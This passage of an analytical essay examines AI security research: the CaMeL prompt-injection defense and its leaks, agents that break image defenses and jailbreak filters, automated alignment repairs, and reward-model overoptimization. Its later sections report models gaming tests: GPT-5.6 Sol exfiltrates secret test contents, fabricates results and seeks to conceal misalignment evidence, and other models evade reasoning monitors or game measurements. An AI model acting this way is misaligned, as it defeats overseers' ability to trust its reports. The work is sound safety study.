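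Each CaMeL policy also applies to only one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team that wants its agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes, a rule CaMeL has no natural way to express. And if the last step of a long plan breaks a policy, CaMeL detects the violation only after the agent has done all the earlier work. *CaMeLoT* therefore checks the whole plan before running it. CaMeL is also significantly slower than simple filters, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

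The interpreter can also fail to mark a variable that depends on a secret, as Garby and colleagues describe. Suppose a plan sets a variable to "rich" and changes it to "poor" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the plan skips the change, so the interpreter never marks the variable as secret. A later line can then send an email if the variable is still "rich", and the recipient learns that the balance is high.

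An attacker couldn't insert these lines, because the planning model doesn't read outside text. The leak matters only if the planning model happens to write similar lines by itself. Garby and colleagues avoided such errors in their own system with a machine-checked proof that secrets can't affect public outputs in this way. CaMeL has no such proof, and its designers called formal verification a crucial direction for further work.

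### Robustness, or a way around it

Under CaMeL, an attack succeeds only if the agent does something harmful, even if a planted instruction deceives the model. The design doesn't make the model harder to deceive. It avoids that problem, much as Carlini had advised alignment researchers to do the year before. But it can make the whole system more robust against harmful actions, which are what matter to someone whose files or money are at risk.

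CaMeL also fits Yudkowsky's idea of deep security, because it works without a model recognizing every attack, as long as the user's request is honest, the records are correct and the policies are sensible. Programmers can inspect and test most of these conditions, but nobody can yet do that reliably with a model's judgement.

This approach works only when the harm comes from an action that software can block. It would not help if an image classifier gave a doctor the wrong label, because the label itself does the damage. CaMeL also does not defend against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker and the answer may be the harm.

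The design is fairly good evidence that its builders have good judgement. Before adding anything to Willison's proposal, they found the attack it would miss, which is close to the order Schneier recommends. They also chose a design whose main protection, unlike that of StruQ and SecAlign, doesn't depend on anticipating the attacker's wording.

But much of CaMeL's design came from other people. Besides Willison's two models, it uses methods from the 1970s for tracking information through programs. Garby's and Zhou's teams drew on the same research, and in their own tests their systems lost less usefulness than CaMeL did. Attack experience may have helped CaMeL's designers choose a good approach, but it evidently isn't the only way to find one.

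CaMeL also hasn't been tested with the adaptive attacks that its designers demand for other defenses. Five of its ten designers, including Carlini and Tramèr, helped write the twelve-defense study, which didn't test CaMeL. The independent reruns on AgentDojo used fixed attacks. Without a proof or a serious adaptive attack on the complete system, this report can't classify CaMeL as held or broken.

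## Whether AI systems can take over the breaking and the repairing

A team that wants to know whether its defense works needs someone who is good at attacks. If a program could do that job, any team could run it, and it would matter much less whether the builders had broken defenses themselves. But Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

They meant designing an attack. Running one was already automatic, since a program like PGD finds adversarial changes to a picture far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues point out that this is unusual in computer security, where people still find most of the best attacks. But a person still had to diagnose each defense and write the attack for it, which AI agents have since begun to do.

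### Breaking image defenses from their code

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents could do the whole job. To collect defenses, they started with nearly all of the 612,495 papers posted to a public archive over ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to about 10,000, and GPT-4o picked out 1,652 that might describe a defense. From these, they chose by hand 211 that had public code and differed enough from one another. Most of the code wouldn't run even after a few hours' work, usually because it needed outdated software or lacked instructions. That left 46 papers with 51 implementations.

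They added 24 defenses from an online course by Carlini and Alexey Kurakin. These also came from the research literature, but the course presents them in code that is as simple and easy to analyze as possible.

An agent gets the defense's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 pictures, and has to return versions of the pictures altered within that budget, using any method it likes. Under the simplest score, a defense is broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals. A program can check this, so nobody has to judge whether an attack was convincing.

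Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that follows the steps a human attacker would take. It gets the defense running, obtains a usable gradient, tries a single FGSM step, and then extends this to a multi-step attack. In July 2025 Carlini and colleagues published higher scores with a newer model and a combination of agents:

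| Attacker | Teaching exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

These scores are more than a year old. Anthropic has released several stronger models since, and nobody seems to have published a score for any model from 2026, so today's agents may score much higher.

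The teaching exercises use real defense ideas, so the gap probably comes more from messy code than from difficult ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 research implementations, and in 20 of those it never got the defense running in a usable form. No model in the March tests broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. An attack researcher would find these problems tedious but not especially hard.

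Another 18 failures fit the 2020 claim better. In these cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet either couldn't get a gradient from the defense or got one that didn't lead to adversarial examples. When a defense masked its gradients in a way that made the multi-step attack fail, the agent never found the right fix, which attack researchers are good at finding. Giving models the published attack on a defense didn't significantly help them.

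A score of 100% may be impossible, because Carlini and colleagues wanted to keep at least one adversarially trained defense in the collection. The strongest known attack on Mądry and colleagues' model, for example, leaves it with just over half of its ordinary accuracy, so that attack wouldn't count as a break.

### Agents that write attack algorithms

Agents have had more success against language models. In *Claudini* (2026), agents such as Claude Opus 4.6 received the code for 33 published attack algorithms and tried to write a better one. These algorithms search for a short text that makes a model give a chosen answer, and they need access to the model's parameters. The agents tested each version with a fixed amount of computing power, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times per run.

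One target was a model that OpenAI released for filtering harmful requests. The best published attack algorithm got 48% of new test requests past it, and the best agent-written one got 80% through. Against the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign, the best published algorithm succeeded 82% of the time after automatic tuning, and the best agent-written one succeeded every time.

*Claudini* describes this as an automated form of adaptive attack. That description fits the attack on the OpenAI filter, which the agents targeted directly, better than the one on Meta SecAlign. The agents used three unrelated models, with random text as the target answer, to develop the algorithm that later beat Meta SecAlign, so it was not adapted to that defense. The algorithm resembles AutoAttack, a strong general-purpose tool, more than the 2020 attacks that were tailored to individual defenses.

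The agents also relied heavily on earlier human work. In the experiment with random text, Opus 4.6 reduced its loss to 0.12 when it had all 33 algorithms, but only to 2.12 when it started with one older algorithm and internet access. Most of the progress came from combining published ideas and adjusting their settings. A builder with such an agent may not need an attack researcher on the team, but still benefits from the attacks that researchers have published.

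Somebody also has to supervise the agent. In one run, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it began to game the measurement, for example by using longer attack text than the rules allowed. Human attackers can break the rules too, as Fort found when he checked the attack on his own defense.

### What a builder can do with an automated attacker

Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. The agents in the March 2025 tests cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, so a conference with 100 defense papers could have attacked all of them for under $400, if the code ran. This could help with the incentive problem Carlini described, because reviewers could run the attacks even if designers didn't want to break their own work. But at the success rates in the table, many flawed defenses would have survived, and their designers might have cited the result as evidence of robustness.

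*Claudini* proposes that every new defense should, at a minimum, withstand agents of this kind. A builder still has to decide what it means when such an attack fails. *APEX* (2026) describes a defense for agents that use tools. Its designers tried an automated attacker on AgentDojo, the office-task benchmark, and left it out of their reported stress tests because it did little better than the ready-made attacks. They noted that this finding applied only to the attacker and model they had tried.

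That was a reasonable decision, but it shows why an automated attacker can't fully replace experience. Someone still has to work out whether the defense is strong or the attacker is weak, and if the attacker is weak, find or build a better one.

### Five hundred people against one program

Nasr and colleagues held an online contest as part of their study of twelve defenses. The more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on one prompt-based defense and 178 on another. On a subset of the cases, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants together 100% of the time.

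The comparison favors the humans because a case counts as a human success if any participant solves it. If each of 500 people independently has a 1% chance of breaking a given case, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.3% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰). The group could therefore beat a program that is far better than the typical participant. It would be fairer to compare one participant with one program, given the same number of attempts, or to compare the whole group with a large collection of different programs.

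Language models also find more attacks when their results are pooled. *Adaptive Adversaries* tested them as attackers in 21 scenarios, letting them see earlier answers and change tactics. They succeeded at most 1% of the time with one attempt, and between 8.3% and 19.0% of the time with up to 15 rounds. Three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one alone. Because this figure counts attacks rather than scenarios, the share of scenarios broken may have risen by less.

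The pooled human result is still the right one for a company deciding whether its model is safe to release, because the company has to worry about everyone who might attack the model. But the result provides little evidence about whether a person or a program is the better attacker.

### Automated repairs

Repairing a model is harder to score than breaking it, because a fix has to remove the failure without damaging the model's other behavior. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) presented an agent that repairs safety failures through further training. They reported improvements on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), political bias and one type of jailbreak.

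Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tried this on ten kinds of failure. The work came mostly from Anthropic, whose model Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. For each failure, the process went like this:

1. Five agents read earlier research, and each proposed a training method.
2. Another copy of Claude checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions or copying a stronger model's answers.
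3. The agent used the method to train a small open model for about half an hour.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five safety benchmarks, and rejected the method if the model had become clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
5. The agents read one another's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

A method's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closes. If a model behaves safely in 40% of tests before training and 70% afterwards, the method has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the benchmark scores with a geometric mean, so a method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero overall.

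| Failure | Gap closed by the best automated method | Human ideas tested |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 96% | 5 |
| Deception | 82% | 6 |
| Prompt injection | 79% | 3 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 7 |
| Social bias | 60% | 4 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | None |
| Power seeking | 41% | 1 |
| Hallucination | 40% | None |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | None |
| Sycophancy | 26% | 4 |

For every failure, the top method also improved results on another benchmark that the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues found and excluded 39 cases of cheating among 1,601 methods. In most of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

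The human ideas came from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had co-written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented and tested. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the researchers worked on. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed only 10% of the gap.

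Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. They also warn that the automated figure is too high because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good, chance alone would typically put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above the true value. Researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might also have had better ideas.

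The attack contest favoured people because hundreds of them competed against one program, whereas this comparison favours the agents, which learned from about 150 results while each person submitted an idea without seeing any. The agents' lead on jailbreaks is probably too large to be luck, but much of it may come from the feedback rather than better ideas.

### Whether the repairs faced an adaptive attack

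Chen and colleagues tested the repairs mainly on fixed benchmarks. For jailbreaks, the benchmarks included three kinds of attack during the search and an unfamiliar kind afterwards. The researchers also used Petri, in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and questions the model for up to five turns. The repaired models did better than the originals in almost all of these audits. Petri is a harder test than a fixed list of prompts, but its auditor looked for bad behaviour in general and did not design attacks on particular repairs.

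The repairs therefore can't be counted as either held or broken. This uncertainty matters most for jailbreaks and prompt injection, where real attackers will look for remaining weaknesses. Meta SecAlign also did well against fixed attacks until adaptive ones broke it. For a failure like hallucination, which usually happens without an attacker, new benchmarks and audits are better evidence of whether a repair works.

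Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 write training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. The result closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve scores on that same kind of audit, so the audit wasn't an independent test of the repair. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents can't work this way on a failure nobody knows how to measure.

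An automated attacker could supply part of the missing test. When agents search for repairs, other agents like those in *Claudini* could attack each proposed repair with full knowledge of how it works, and the evaluator could reject any repair that fails. SecPO already trains a model against attacks that adapt to it, but its designers chose that training method themselves rather than having agents search for it.

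## Whether making AI safe is an adversarial problem

Experience with broken defenses is useful for AI safety only if unsafe AI systems fail in a similar way, because something has searched for their flaws. Three different things could be doing the searching:

- people who attack a model that a company has deployed
- a training program that raises a model's score by exploiting mistakes in whatever does the scoring
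- a misaligned AI system that looks for gaps in its developers' safeguards

Pope, as explained earlier, denies only that training is an opponent.

### People attacking a deployed model

The lessons from broken defenses apply almost directly to jailbreaks and prompt injection. Attack researchers can use most of what they know, including how to state a threat model, adapt an attack to a defense and recognize a weak test, though gradients help them less with text than with images. But a deceived model isn't necessarily misaligned, and designs like CaMeL can limit the damage a deceived model does.

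### Training against a learned judge

RLHF needs a score for every answer the language model gives during training, and people can't rate them all. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that learns to score new answers from people's choices between pairs of answers. They then train the language model to give answers that score higher.

RLHF resembles an attack on an image classifier. PGD changes a picture to make a fixed classifier mislabel it, and RLHF changes a language model until its answers get high scores from a fixed reward model. Both search for inputs that produce an extreme output from a fixed network, and some of those outputs are mistakes.

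RLHF is only partly like an attack on an image classifier. A picture of a cat should still show a cat after the attack, so any new label is wrong, but RLHF is supposed to improve answers, so a higher score may be deserved. RLHF also normally uses only the judge's scores, not its gradients. And because it trains on many prompts at once, it should mostly find flaws that raise scores on many of them rather than on just one.

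In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how much of a language model's improvement is real when it is optimized against a reward model. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of its comparisons between pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model against each smaller model, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

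The small judge's score kept rising, while true quality rose at first and then fell. Two formulas fitted the change in true quality, R:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

- d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n.
- α and β depend on the judge. A higher α means that quality rises faster at first, and a higher β means that the judge's mistakes cost more as d grows.

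Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. Choosing the best of 6 answers then improves true quality by about 0.75, and choosing the best of about 150 improves it by 1, which is the peak. With 22,000 answers, the improvement falls back to 0.75, and with 24 million it is zero. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

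Random errors in the judge can't easily explain the fall in quality. If the judge's score were true quality plus independent noise of the same size, both following a bell curve, quality would rise by half as much as the score and never drop. Gao and colleagues think the judge fails on answers unlike those it trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, it may keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. Larger judges and more comparisons reduced the problem.

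Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on preferred and rejected answers, as SecAlign does, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted them too. GPT-4 judged quality in those experiments, so the standard for true quality was again a model's judgment.

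### How much a judge's data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how far developers can push before a judge's limited data becomes the obstacle. In a simplified setting where true quality follows a bell curve, they proved that

improvement ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, K is the largest KL divergence the developers allow, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. The judge has no information about answers it has never compared, so it can do no better than pick the best one it has compared. The best of m random draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and this distance grows very slowly with m. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only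 40%. Doubling it from its value at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of truth and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For each judge, they recorded the highest true quality reached at any amount of optimization. The square root of log M fitted these peaks well, much better than M or its square root. Log M fitted almost as well for the smallest judge, so the exact curve is less certain than the finding that growth is slow. They only selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model, and left human preferences and actual training of the model for later work.

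### FAR AI's argument about helper models

FAR AI, a research nonprofit, extended the worry from reward models to alignment research in general in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). Most alignment proposals use helper models to train or check the main system. If the helpers have exploitable flaws and the main system benefits from exploiting them, the proposal fails. FAR AI rated several kinds of proposal:

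| Proposal | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helps people supervise AI | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating examples of good behavior | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Amplifying an imitation by letting it consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
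| Auditing the finished system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are subjective. Imitation is rated safer because training a model to match examples does little to reward deception, though it also tends to limit the model to about human ability. An audit is rated safer than a reward model because the main system doesn't train on the audit's result. The audit still comes under some optimization pressure if developers use it to decide when to stop training or which settings to try next. The automated repairs described in the previous section have this problem, since agents kept the methods that scored well on the benchmarks.

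FAR AI's main evidence that helpers will be exploitable is that other models are, including the Go program KataGo. The adversary mentioned earlier won 97% of its games with less than 14% of the computing power that went into training KataGo. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* claims that no machine learning system for a non-trivial problem has ever withstood a well-resourced attack. That claim is too strong for certified classifiers, which withstand attacks that change the input only slightly, but nobody has a similar certificate for a model that judges essays or computer code.

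FAR AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that it would be solved afterward, and a 35% chance that it never would be. It was most enthusiastic about alignment methods that still work when the AI systems they use as helpers have flaws. Carlini later gave alignment researchers a similar warning.

### Why ordinary training may be a weak opponent

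The experiments by Gao and colleagues also support a more optimistic view. True quality rose before it fell, so developers who stop in time get a better model. A language model with 6 billion parameters also didn't exploit the judge more than one with 1.2 billion. Quality peaked at almost the same distance from the original model for both. But the experiments compared only these two sizes, both tiny by current standards, and the researchers expected their formulas might break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating a judge.

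Developers don't see the true curve as they train, but they can pay people to rate a sample of answers from time to time and stop when the ratings drop. They can also retrain the judge on the model's latest answers. If they use k judges in turn, each for an equal part of the distance, Gao and colleagues calculate that true quality rises by an extra

β · d · log k

At the point where quality would peak with one judge, the improvement is β · d, so using three judges would more than double it. The calculation assumes that each new judge is as good as the last and that the distances add up, but neither assumption was tested.

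Retraining can't correct mistakes that people make themselves. In an earlier experiment, a robotic hand fooled the people rating it by learning to look as if it was grasping a ball. FAR AI adds that a model might exploit a judge faster than people can correct the judge.

Developers can avoid learned judges when a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding. They have fewer options for work that requires judgement. Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that models scored philosophical arguments worse than people did when tested by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's staff also found none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

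The optimists' best argument is that average behavior is often what matters. If a judge slightly overrates long answers, the chatbot becomes tedious, but that isn't a catastrophe. However, optimization changes the cases being averaged. A judge that is right about 99% of ordinary answers may be wrong about most of the answers that training produces. So developers can rely on averages only if they keep measuring them on the optimized model, with a judge or people that the training didn't use.

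Attack researchers' diagnostic skills carry over well to this problem, because someone has to notice when a score is too good to be true, as with the image defenses whose accuracy rose under attack. Their attacks matter less, because training already searches for the judge's weaknesses. Their experience with adversarial training could also help make a judge more robust, but they would still have to decide which answers deserve a high score, which they can't learn from breaking classifiers.

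### A system that looks for gaps itself

The online essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* compares a misaligned AI to a bridge that searches for its own weak points, hides them, and waits for a chance to collapse. It argues that partial oversight may only move the problem. If guards start watching the office block where prisoners are digging a tunnel, the prisoners can dig in the next one.

A commenter replied, much as Pope does, that developers should aim never to create such an opponent. That requires a very low rate of failure, but the failures would be accidents, not the work of something already trying to defeat the developers. However, one accident could create an opponent, which would then make the mistake hard to correct. This seems a fair description of what both sides want, but it doesn't specify how low the rate has to be or how anyone would measure it.

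There is now some evidence that models look for gaps in their tests. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. On one task, it hid code in its early submissions to reveal what the secret tests contained. On another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

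The result depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. OpenAI also admits in its own safety report that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results, according to *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026).

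This is good evidence that a capable model will sometimes attack the rule that scores it, even when a program checks its work. It is much weaker evidence that a model has hidden aims, because the cheating served only the task at hand. Training that rewarded passing tests by any means could have taught models to cheat, but METR didn't investigate the cause, and it thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can also affect how often they do.

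METR found the openness of the cheating partly reassuring. If OpenAI's monitoring caught this, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR already had some reason for concern, because OpenAI had reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

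Later models misbehave less on some tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. UA.News reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* that the testing company Gray Swan found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited the scoring in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios, compared with 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide range suggests that capable models don't inevitably cheat, and that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating.

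But the improvement is hard to interpret. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was in a test than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognizes tests could behave well in them but not elsewhere. A low score is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model that couldn't recognize tests, though these results don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves differently outside them.

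Attack researchers' habits are valuable against a misaligned AI, particularly assuming that the opponent knows the defense and asking what a test would miss. But here they would have to build the defense, so their record of building defenses matters more than the number they have broken. When they attacked image classifiers, they moved last and could check at once whether the label had changed. A misaligned AI would move after the researchers did, and nobody can simply look up whether it has hidden aims.

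### Evidence that would separate the views

Someone could repeat the experiment by Gao and colleagues with current models, real training and human raters. If more capable models reach the peak sooner, or the fall after it gets steeper, training resembles a strong attacker more closely. If better or fresher judges keep delaying the peak, Pope's expectation of ordinary engineering looks more reasonable. The 2026 study can't settle this because it varied the judge and its data but always optimized the same language model.

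Developers could also train a model not to cheat on one set of tests, then measure it on very different ones that it doesn't recognize as tests. If cheating stays rare, they have probably changed the model's general behavior. If it returns, the model has mostly learned which tests to be careful in. METR says outsiders can't rule out this second possibility with an ordinary evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
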